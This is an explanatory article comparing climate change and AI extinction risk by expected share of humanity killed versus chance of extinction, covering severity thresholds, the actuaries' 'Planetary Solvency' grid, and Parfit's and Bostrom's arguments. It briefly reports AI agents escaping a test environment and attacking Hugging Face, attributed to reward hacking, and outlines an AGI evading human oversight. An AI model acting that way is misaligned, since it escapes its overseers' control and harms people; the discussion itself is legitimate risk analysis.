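# Climate change and AI extinction risk ranked by share of humanity killed and by chance of extinction

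## Two ways to say which danger is worse

Climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) both appear on lists of the gravest dangers to humanity, but people disagree about which is worse, partly because they use different measures. Some rank dangers by the share of people they would probably kill, and others by the chance that they would kill everyone. A disaster that is likely to kill hundreds of millions but has almost no chance of causing extinction can rank above a very improbable extinction event on the first measure and below it on the second.

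### The public comparison in autumn 2026

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that until recently his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change rather than extinction from AI. After agreeing to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, he felt he ought to examine the question properly. He wanted readers to take the danger seriously, but said he was far too uncertain to persuade them of any particular position.

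Many others were asking the same question that autumn. In July, AI agents that the company OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. The science writer Philip Ball recounted these events with some impatience in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the AI industry has imposed the whole story, and that critics should attack its framing instead of arguing over the probabilities.

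In The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), Chico Harlan described both climate change and AI as frightening and human-made. In The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), an opinion writer accepted that climate change will cost trillions and kill many people but insisted that it "will not be the end of us". On this argument, a one in twenty chance that everyone dies soon is worse than the deaths of a great many people over decades.

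Two months later, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues (2026) reached the opposite ranking in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They called any rational estimate of AI doom "minuscule" and wrote that climate change itself poses an existential risk. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben (2026), in *A human environmentalism*, also put climate first, calling it "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced. However, he took seriously the warnings that AI could kill "most or all of us", and thought them a good reason to stop the technology while that is still possible.

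Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told an interviewer that AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths", although it is "pretty hard to get to 100%" (Herb Scribner, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, 2026). A billion deaths would be about one person in eight. That is an appalling toll if dangers are ranked by the number of dead, but it would be extinction only if the other seven billion people died too.

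### The 2023 statement and its missing item

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, had already compared the two dangers in May 2023. He called climate change a huge risk but said AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). His reason concerned the remedies as well as the size of the dangers. People know what to do about climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), but he thought it was not at all clear what to do about AI. Urgency in this sense is a judgement about where effort should go next, and someone could share it while believing that climate change will kill more people.

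At the end of that month Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that has shaped the discussion since. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It does not mention climate change. The words "such as" introduce examples, and neither the statement nor the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives a reason for choosing them, so the wording does not support the conclusion that climate change is a lesser problem. The signatories included climate scientists, among them Alan Robock of Rutgers University. McKibben also signed, and three years later he still considered the greenhouse effect the biggest threat.

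### What each danger is

Climate change here means warming that people cause, mainly by burning fossil fuels. It kills people directly through heatwaves and floods. It also brings droughts that ruin harvests and leave people hungry, and it helps some diseases spread into new places. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports that these effects grow more severe as temperatures rise, with major consequences for mortality worldwide.

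Conflict is the least direct way climate change could kill people, and its deaths are the hardest to count. Daniel Holz, a physicist, chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, he described a scenario in which farmland fails, tens or hundreds of millions of people leave their homes, states fight over water and arable land, and one of those wars may become nuclear. Holz agreed that heat and storms alone would probably kill far fewer people in the coming decades than a nuclear war. But he objected to counting only those deaths, because he thinks climate change makes every other disaster much more likely.

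AI could also do harm in several ways, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three. Armed forces could use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI could help escalate a crisis. It could also advance other sciences, especially biology, faster than people can understand or govern the results, which would help anyone trying to build a new pathogen. Gates was referring to this kind of malicious use when he spoke of a billion deaths.

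Loss of control is the route most closely linked to extinction. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that acts on its own and plans better than people do. If its goals differed somewhat from what its makers intended, it could come to treat human oversight as an obstacle and find ways around it. It might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, killing people as a side effect. A sufficiently capable system could do this out of indifference to human survival, without hating humanity.

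Climate change is under way, and researchers can measure its harms and project them forward. Human extinction has never happened, so the case for extinction by AI depends on reasoning about systems more capable than today's and on early incidents whose meaning people dispute, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Spectator's writer offered the attack as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical. Hattiangadi and colleagues attributed it to reward hacking, a familiar fault in which a system completes its task in a way that its designers did not intend, and they held OpenAI responsible for removing safeguards and supervising the agents badly. The two readings are partly compatible, because a system can do damage outside its makers' control whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

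### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide, but there is no agreed threshold for how much harm qualifies. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. That is about 800 million people today, eighty times the first proposal's death threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, which meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second.

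Human extinction is the death of every human being, a much harder condition to meet than a very large death toll. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Few imaginable global catastrophes would end in extinction.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. This definition, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes cases in which people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers. It causes confusion in public argument because many writers use "existential" to mean "extinction". Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate change an existential risk, and the Spectator's writer replies, in effect, that it will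 not wipe out humanity. Both would be right if climate change could cause permanent ruin but would leave survivors.

The popular expression "p(doom)", meaning the probability of doom, is even less precise. When Holz was asked for his figure, he first asked whether doom meant extinction or "just some really, really bad things". He settled on the end of civilisation, with people perhaps still alive but without electricity or working governments. In the same conversation, Shapira asked about the death of at least half the population. Gowers was writing only about extinction. These are three different events, so a probability for one is little help in estimating the others.

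The Spectator essay slips from one measure of danger to another. It says that no climatologist has ever claimed a one in four chance of nobody being alive in 2040, then reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. But as quoted in the essay, Amodei does not say that everybody dies, and he gives no date.

### Two hazards in two orders

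The difference between the measures is clearer with two invented hazards than with the real cases. Hazard A has a 50% chance of killing 10% of all people, and Hazard B has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each does no harm otherwise. Suppose also that humanity recovers fully if A strikes.

The share killed is the fraction of people alive at the time who die because of the catastrophe. To find the expected share killed, multiply the share killed in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add the results:

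- Hazard A: (0.50 × 10%) + (0.50 × 0%) = 5%
- Hazard B: (0.01 × 100%) + (0.99 × 0%) = 1%

| | Chance that it strikes | Share killed if it strikes | Expected share killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Hazard B | 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

A is five times worse than B by expected share of humanity killed. In a world of eight billion people, that means 400 million expected deaths from A and 80 million from B. By chance of extinction, B is worse, because A has no chance of causing it. Both rankings are correct, and they differ only because the measure differs.

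An expected share is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast. In the example, hazard A kills either nobody or 800 million people, and hazard B kills either nobody or everybody, so neither can kill 5% of people.

Dangers can be ranked by the expected share of humanity killed or by the chance of extinction. The expected share killed is a disaster's probability multiplied by its severity, so a likely disaster of moderate size can rank above an unlikely one that kills everyone. The chance of extinction is only the probability that everyone dies. Someone who calls one danger "the greater threat" could be using either measure.

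Gowers counted expected deaths for a danger that people usually discuss in terms of the chance of extinction. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation treats extinction only as a very large death toll. By the same method, removing hazard A would be worth five times as much as removing hazard B.

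### Facts and values

Some of the dispute over climate change and AI is about facts. In the example, suppose a new study raises B's probability from 1% to 6%. B's expected share killed also rises to 6%, so B now ranks first on both measures. People who disagreed only because they used different measures would then agree about the order.

Much of the autumn's argument was factual in this way, even where writers appealed to the special horror of extinction. The Spectator essay cites an estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change. Over thirty years that comes to 7.5 million people, or about 0.1% of those now alive. If AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone, the expected share killed is 5%. If both figures were right, AI would rank first by either measure and the reader would not need to decide how bad extinction is, but that conclusion depends on the one in twenty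 figure.

Hattiangadi and colleagues dispute that kind of number in their criticism of a paper by Alan Chan and others, who observe that AI already does much of the work of AI research and predict that it will do all of it by 2028. The critics reply that progress could stall at many points, such as hardware or data, and that nobody has a precise plan for reaching AGI. These are fair reasons to doubt a confident date, but weaker reasons to conclude, as they do, that the probability of doom must be "vanishingly slim", because a route nobody knows could still be short.

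The same researchers expect new AI data centres to draw much of their extra power from fossil fuels, so the race to build AGI would add to warming. This makes it harder to score the two dangers separately. Holz had a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons. He asked whether the deaths would count as caused by AI or by nuclear war if an AI system in the chain of command launched the weapons by mistake.

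The other part of the dispute is about values, because two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which hazard to prevent first. A is fifty times as likely to strike as B, so a person who ranks B first must think that extinction is more than fifty times as bad as the death of 10% of humanity. By death toll alone, it is only ten times as bad. That person must therefore believe that extinction is much worse than its death toll implies, for example because it also prevents every later generation. Better climate models and more tests of AI systems could correct the probabilities, but they could not show whether that belief is true.

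## Share of humanity killed as a measure, and its faults

The share of humanity killed comes from a subtraction and a division. Count the people who die in a period when a catastrophe strikes, subtract the number who would have died in that period anyway, and divide by the number of people alive at the start:

share killed = (deaths with the catastrophe − deaths without it) ÷ people alive at the start

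Suppose a catastrophe strikes and 100 million people die in a year when 60 million would normally die. The catastrophe has killed 40 million people, or 0.5% of a world population of eight billion. Epidemiologists call these 40 million "excess deaths". They count deaths from pandemics and heatwaves this way because a death certificate often lists only the final cause, such as heart failure, and not the heat that brought it on.

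Analysts estimate the expected share killed by a future hazard because there are no deaths to count yet. For both past and future catastrophes, they have to choose the period, decide what would have happened without the catastrophe, and decide whose deaths to include. Most of the measure's faults come from those choices.

### Why people use it

A death is a fairly definite event, and people in every country agree that it is bad. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for research into the worst climate outcomes and described direct estimates of casualties as "a necessary moral noneconomic measure of climate risk". A count of deaths gives everyone equal weight, whereas economic measures can give a very different picture because the death of someone who earns little hardly changes world output.

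A share also allows comparison between hazards and between dates. An asteroid, a famine and a hostile AI system have little in common physically, but each could in principle kill a tenth of humanity. Death counts are harder to compare across dates because the population grows. A billion deaths would have been about 14% of humanity in 2010 and would be 12.5% now.

A researcher can also estimate the share of humanity killed without deciding what humanity could have become and which of those futures would have been good, while identifying an existential catastrophe requires some idea of both. Kemp and colleagues called the usual definition of existential catastrophe "deeply ambiguous" and a poor foundation for scientific work. They would welcome a democratic debate about long-term values but saw no need to wait for one before studying how very large numbers of people might die.

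Deaths can be counted in principle, but few researchers have tried to count those that matter most to this ranking. Kemp and colleagues cited a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change. Only 189 of the papers (9%) had a dedicated discussion of the more extreme health effects or of knock-on dangers such as famine, migration and conflict.

### Where the thresholds lie

Many researchers ask whether the share killed passes a threshold instead of reporting the share itself. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) collects competing definitions of that threshold, which differ widely. David Morrison chose 25% of the world's population in 1992, and the US National Research Council chose one billion deaths in 2010.

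The lowest threshold, roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, comes from a 2008 book by Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, which Baum reviewed. They would count a disaster that killed 10 million people but not one that killed 10,000, and they left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off.

The Global Challenges Foundation, which set the 10% threshold, has also sorted dangers without counting deaths. Its 2015 list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, includes extreme climate change and AI because each might have an impact that is "infinite" for all practical purposes, such as the end of civilisation or of human life. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) also gave no number, referring only to scenarios that could kill "a significant portion of the human population".

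Kemp and colleagues defined two levels by share of humanity killed, decimation at 10% and catastrophe at 25%. Both also require severe disruption of critical global systems, such as food supply, and losses within "years or decades". They meant 10% to mark a loss that has happened before and 25% an unprecedented one, and they called the thresholds "partly arbitrary". Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, used five levels, the highest being half of humanity.

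| Who set the threshold | Category | Share of humanity killed | Deaths in a world of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | about 0.1% | 10 million (or $10 trillion in damage) |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Global catastrophe | 10% | 800 million |
| National Research Council | Global catastrophe | 12.5% | 1 billion |
| Morrison | Global catastrophe | 25% | 2 billion |
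| Kemp and colleagues | Decimation | 10% | 800 million |
| Kemp and colleagues | Catastrophe | 25% | 2 billion |
| Trust and colleagues | Limited | 1% | 80 million |
| Trust and colleagues | Severe | 5% | 400 million |
| Trust and colleagues | Decimation | 10% | 800 million |
| Trust and colleagues | Catastrophic | 25% | 2 billion |
| Trust and colleagues | Extreme | 50% | 4 billion |

The highest threshold in the table is 400 times the lowest. If the 1918 influenza killed 3% of humanity, which is within the range of estimates, it was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but only "limited" on the five-level scale.

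### The actuaries' severity scale

*Planetary Solvency* has caused more public confusion than any other work in the table. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the UK professional body for people who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, published the report with the University of Exeter in January 2025. Trust and colleagues wanted governments to monitor climate and nature the way an insurer monitors its own solvency.

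An appendix contains a grid with a row for each of five levels of severity and a column each for the economy, human mortality, climate, nature and society. The "extreme" row includes a loss of at least half of world GDP, more than four billion deaths, and warming of 3°C or more by 2050. The "catastrophic" row includes a GDP loss of at least 25%, more than two billion deaths, and warming of 2°C or more by 2050.

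Many people read across the rows and concluded that actuaries had predicted four billion deaths at 3°C. The Guardian reported that there "could be" that many. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, helped start a campaign called 4 Billion Dead and told audiences that the figure came from an analysis by the British insurance sector.

David Armstrong McKay, the climate researcher who wrote climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), spoke to one of the report's authors, who agreed that no specific scientific analysis supported the death figures. The supplementary material contains calculations for GDP but none for deaths. Trust and colleagues had left mortality out of their own assessment because they found very little research on large-scale loss of life from these dangers.

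The origin of the percentages is still unclear. Trust and colleagues wrote that they had adapted their impact scale from *Climate Endgame*, co-written by one of them, Timothy Lenton. That explains the steps at 10% and 25%, but *Climate Endgame* has no steps at 1%, 5% or 50%. Spratt (2026) reported in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* that Luke Kemp, the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, denied being the source of the four billion figure and said that his paper makes no forecasts about mortality. Spratt suspects that Trust and colleagues copied the percentages from the GDP column, where the same five figures appear. He calls equating the two a brave assumption, since American GDP fell by 30% between 1929 and 1933 and death rates did not rise.

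The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries clarifies on the web page for its *Planetary Solvency* that the grid should be read down each column, not across the rows. It compares the grid to hospital triage, where a very high body temperature and a failing organ may both be "critical" but one need not cause the other. On this reading, *Planetary Solvency* would rate four billion deaths as extreme whatever the global temperature.

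The clarification is a good answer to the complaint that nobody derived the numbers. A threshold is a definition, and deciding that four billion deaths would be extreme doesn't require a climate model. However, Armstrong McKay's informant had described the figures as a hypothetical worst case against which to measure risk, which is closer to a claim about what warming could do. The lowest level is also odd, because Trust and colleagues rated present-day mortality as "limited", a category that begins at 80 million deaths, and gave no period over which to count them.

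### Cliffs at the threshold

With a threshold of 10%, a pandemic that killed 9.9% of people would not count as a global catastrophe, but one that killed 10% would. In a world of eight billion people, the two tolls are 792 million and 800 million, and the extra eight million deaths seem unlikely to change the nature of the event. Kemp and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked readers to treat their thresholds as general heuristics, not firm boundaries.

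The expected share killed has no such sudden jump, since it would score the two pandemics at 9.9% and 10%. Forecasters still use thresholds because they are convenient. A forecaster can give one probability that at least a tenth of humanity will die, and people can later check whether it happened, whereas an expected share requires a probability for every possible death toll.

Thresholds also affect whether uncertain hazards count as global catastrophic risks. Baum counts a possible event as one if there is some chance, or some non-trivial chance, that its severity will exceed the threshold. He concludes that uncertainty strengthens the case for including climate change, because a wide range of possible outcomes is more likely to include some above it.

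Suppose two hazards are certain to strike, and each has an expected toll of 6% of humanity. Researchers know that the first will kill between 5% and 7%. For the second, they know only that the toll lies between 0% and 12%, with every value in that range equally likely. The first hazard has no chance of killing more than 10%, while the second has a 2 in 12 chance, or about 17%. The two hazards tie when ranked by expected share killed, but only the second counts under a 10% threshold.

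If a hazard's expected toll is above the threshold, ignorance instead lowers its chance of passing that threshold. A toll between 11% and 13% is certain to pass 10%, but a toll between 6% and 18% has only a two in three chance. Baum would classify both hazards as global catastrophic risks, but anyone who ranks dangers by their chance of passing the threshold would put the better-understood one first. New research could therefore change how two dangers rank on a threshold measure without changing their expected death tolls.

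### Slow deaths and fast deaths

One forecasting series counts the loss of 10% of humanity only if it happens within five years, while Kemp and colleagues allow "years or decades". This matters a great deal for climate change. Suppose that warming killed people at an even pace for fifty years until the toll reached 10% of today's eight billion:

- Over fifty years: 800 million deaths, or 10%
- In each year: 16 million deaths, or 0.2%
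- In any five years: 80 million deaths, or 1%

Kemp and colleagues would count this as decimation if food supply or other critical systems also failed. The deaths in five years would be a tenth of what the five-year test requires. About 60 million people now die each year, so the disaster would raise the world's deaths by about a quarter for half a century. But the world's population is growing by about 70 million a year, so it would at first keep growing, and a forecaster looking for a fall in population would miss the disaster.

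A five-year test is a reasonable measure of shock. A country that loses people slowly can train new doctors and move its farms, but a sudden loss may overwhelm hospitals, harvests and governments at the same time. The test is misleading for comparing the total deaths from a slow danger and a fast one, because it leaves out most of the deaths from the slow danger.

Leaving the period open is worse. Trust and colleagues warn against arbitrary cut-off dates such as 2100, but their mortality column has no dates, and Spratt asked what four billion deaths could mean without dates. Spread over the fifty years or so before the world reaches 3°C, the deaths would average 80 million a year, more than now die of all causes. Spread over the thousand years that the seas might take to rise, they would average four million a year, or one death in sixteen if other deaths stayed at 60 million a year. It would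 also be wrong in that case to call the victims half of humanity, because nearly all of them, and of the people they lived among, would belong to later generations.

Over very long windows, excess deaths stop being a useful measure. Almost everyone alive today will have died within 120 years whether or not a catastrophe strikes, so the number of excess deaths among them would be close to zero even if a catastrophe killed half of them in the first year. A long window therefore requires counting deaths that came early, or years of life lost. For shorter periods, the best remedy is to publish the toll for several windows, such as five years and fifty, so that readers can see both the shock and the total.

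### Deaths with several causes

Climate change often kills through hunger, disease or war, so few of its victims' death certificates will mention it. Even deaths from heat are hard to attribute to climate change. The Lancet Countdown, a regular review of health and climate change, estimated 546,000 heat-related deaths a year, but Spratt notes that warming did not cause all of them.

Counting deaths by final cause would attribute very few to climate change, since most would be counted under war and hunger. Attributing every death in any war that a drought helped to start to climate change would be just as wrong. Subtracting the deaths that would have happened without climate change from the total gives a principled figure between the two, because it counts the people who would otherwise have lived.

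However, tolls calculated this way can add up to more than the number of people who died. Suppose a drought ruins harvests, exporting countries then ban food exports, and 40 million people starve, but nobody would have starved if only one of these had happened. Each is then responsible for all 40 million deaths, so the two tolls add up to 80 million.

Each figure still correctly measures how many lives preventing that one cause would save. The mistake is to add such figures together, or to attribute all the shared deaths to one danger. The same applies to AI. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a pathogen, AI would be responsible for the deaths only if the group would have failed without it.

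The measure can include indirect deaths if they are weighted by their probability. Suppose that warming raises the chance of a nuclear war from 1% to 1.2%, and that such a war would kill a quarter of humanity. Warming then adds 0.2% × 25%, or 0.05%, to the expected share killed, which is about four million people. This calculation answers Daniel Holz's objection to counting only direct deaths, but there is no reliable way to estimate the 0.2-point increase.

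Kemp and colleagues avoid the problem by not dividing deaths among causes. They call something a global catastrophic threat if it is "a plausible and significant contributor" to the total risk. This definition is easier to defend than a number of deaths, but it cannot be used to rank one contributor as worse than another.

The toll also depends on how people respond. In the Gulf states, oil and gas revenue pays for desalination plants, air conditioning and imported food, so heat that would kill many people in a poor country kills fewer there. An estimate of deaths from a given amount of warming therefore depends partly on a forecast of wealth and policy.

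### Who dies, and what happens to the living

The share of humanity killed doesn't show who died. A disaster that kills 800 million people scores 10% whether the deaths are spread evenly, with every country losing a tenth of its people, or all occur in sub-Saharan Africa, killing well over half of that region's population.

Deaths from climate change would probably be spread very unevenly. Kemp and colleagues calculated that in a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people in 2070 would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. These places overlap closely with countries that already have fragile governments. If one in five of those two billion people died, the toll would be 400 million, or 5% of today's population. That would be ruinous for the regions concerned but only half the 10% threshold.

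The measure gives little weight to the destruction of a small nation. If every inhabitant of a country of half a million people died, and perhaps a language was lost with them, the deaths would amount to about 0.006% of humanity.

The share of humanity killed also leaves out who is responsible for the deaths. Joshua Pearce, an engineer whom Spratt cites, expects that mainly richer people will be responsible for the deaths of mainly poorer people. This matters to anyone who thinks that killing others is worse than failing to prevent a natural disaster.

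The best defence of this measure is that a count is meant to give every death equal weight. Weighting some deaths more heavily would require deciding whose death is worse, and it is dangerous to ask a government or a panel of experts to do that. It is safer to count everyone once and publish the figures by region and income beside the total.

The measure also leaves out survivors, which is harder to excuse. Spratt quotes an estimate that the additional heatwaves and droughts of 2023 were associated with 123.7 million more people in moderate or severe food insecurity than in an average year between 1981 and 2010. The share killed would count only those who died of food insecurity, and it omits people who survive but lose their homes, health or country. Kemp and colleagues accepted this, and wrote that illness and cultural and economic loss also need attention.

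Public health researchers partly remedy this with the disability-adjusted life year, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness or injury, weighted by severity. This also takes account of age, since a child who dies loses more years than an old person does. But the weights are value judgements, and there is no accepted weight for the loss of a homeland. Trust and colleagues used a simpler method, putting deaths in one column and other kinds of damage in columns beside it. This loses less information but doesn't produce a single ranking, because one danger can be worse than another in one column and better in the next.

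### The last percentage point

The measure gives every percentage point, about 80 million people, the same value. A rise in the toll from 10% to 11%, which would leave more than seven billion people alive, therefore counts as much as a rise from 99% to 100%, which would leave no survivors.

Compare the certain death of a tenth of humanity with a one in ten chance that everyone dies:

| | Expected share killed | Chance that at least 10% die | Chance of extinction |
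|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity certainly dies | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| One in ten chance that everyone dies | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose one catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, and another, a tenth as likely, would kill everyone. The two are equally bad by expected share killed. The first looks ten times worse if we measure the chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, but only the second has any chance of causing extinction.

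One can accept the tie by taking a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who will never be born then lose nothing, so the deaths themselves are most of what matters, and the last death is no worse than the first. Nor does the chance that very large losses do disproportionate harm well before 100% count against treating equal increases in the share killed as equally bad. The death of a quarter of humanity might wreck the systems that feed everyone else, but anyone who starved as a result would already be counted among the dead.

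The share of humanity killed leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Largely because of those generations, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that going from 99% dead to 100% dead would be much worse than going from peace to 99% dead.

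## Why extinction may be worse than any number of deaths short of it

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Few people would dispute that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, which is also the larger difference in deaths. He himself thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

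Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of people, because humanity's future could be so long. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history took a day, everything so far would take less than a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% could rebuild, and humanity could still have most of that history, but extinction would end it.

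Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, put numbers on the comparison. He supposed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and that survivors of the 99% war would need at most a thousand years to restore the population:

- Peace: 10 billion people × 1 billion years = 10 billion billion years of human life
- 99% killed: the same, minus just under 8,000 billion years of life during the recovery
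- 100% killed: none

The war that kills 99% of humanity destroys just under 8,000 billion years of life. If it also kills the last 1%, the loss is more than 9 billion billion years, over a million times as much.

Parfit's ranking would hold even if the future were much shorter. Ten billion people live a total of 8,000 billion years over eight centuries. On Pettigrew's other assumptions, losing the last 1% is therefore the greater loss if humanity would otherwise have lasted more than about 1,600 years.

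Parfit thought that people with very different values would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would object that extinction prevents all the happiness future people would have felt. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

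The argument has four premises, and each has its critics:

- Survivors of a catastrophe just short of extinction would probably recover.
- Humanity's future could be very long.
- That future would be good on balance.
- The loss of future lives or achievements counts as a loss, even though nobody alive suffers it.

### Bostrom's numbers

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) turned Parfit's comparison into a guide for setting priorities. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future could contain 10 million billion (10¹⁶) lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

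Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. He estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵² lives if computer minds are counted. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting from an impersonal concern for humanity.

Timothy Gowers estimated that a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction from AI would save over eight million lives, counting only people now living. By Bostrom's method, the same cut would save 10 trillion lives, more than a million times as many. His method assumes, as he stated openly, that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet.

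### What people say when asked

Parfit was right about how most people would answer. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people from the British and American public and among students at Oxford. In their first study, of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, and participants on average rated preventing it as more important to fund than areas such as education and health care.

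The researchers then tested Parfit's comparison on other participants. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% killed and 100% killed. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% killed worst, usually more than four in five participants, then said which of the two differences was greater.

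Some participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third kept the human deaths but reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, pointing out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would have no future after extinction. The "utopia" version described a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. The table shows the percentage who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

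| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the usual ranking, 86% agreed with Parfit in the version without additions and 95% in the utopia version.

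The researchers concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder roughly doubled agreement with Parfit by mentioning facts that participants could have worked out for themselves, which is good evidence of neglect. The evidence that people concentrate on immediate deaths is weaker. Even when the catastrophe killed nobody but made people sterile, most participants thought the step to 80% was the greater one, and among Americans the rise from 19% to 29% was not statistically significant.

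Participants in the utopia version were told to assume three of Parfit's premises, namely that survivors recover, that the future is long, and that it is good. Most then agreed with him. Much of the public's disagreement with Parfit may therefore come from doubting those premises or not thinking about them. The quarter to a third who still disagreed may believe that people who are never born lose nothing.

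A majority can be wrong about ethics, and the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, but reflective people can share a mistake. The researchers also asked only which difference was greater. Someone who thought the last 20% of deaths slightly worse than the first 80% would count as agreeing with Parfit but would have no reason to accept Bostrom's numbers.

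### How long the future would be

Parfit's ranking depends heavily on whether the survivors could recover. If a war killed 99% of people and the survivors had less than an even chance of ever rebuilding, most of humanity's expected future would already be lost. The difference between peace and that war would then be greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

It also depends on how long humanity can expect to last, which may be far less than the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad worked out what follows if a danger of extinction recurs every century. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. The future is then worth the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

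value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that people can cut this century's risk by some fraction *f* but cannot affect later risks. The chance of extinction this century falls by *f* × *r*, and surviving the century is worth *v* ÷ *r*, counting this century and the expected centuries after it. The cut is therefore worth *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Whether the risk began at 20% or at 2%, cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and removing it entirely is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more risk but saves a shorter expected future, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

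The same model can reverse Parfit's ranking. Suppose that survivors of the 99% war need ten centuries to recover and face a 20% risk of extinction in each. They have about an 11% chance of lasting that long, so if we ignore the small population living in the meantime, the expected future falls from 4 centuries to about 0.4. The war then removes about 3.6 centuries, and killing the last 1% removes 0.4. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the war removes about 10 centuries and killing the last 1% removes 989. Survivors without missiles or laboratories might face less danger than we do, which would support Parfit's ranking, but it holds only if the risk is fairly low over the long run.

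Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, made a related criticism of Bostrom's estimate, that a reduction of one in 100 million is larger than it sounds. It saves 100 million expected lives only if it raises humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years by that much. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century, around a hundred thousand times higher.

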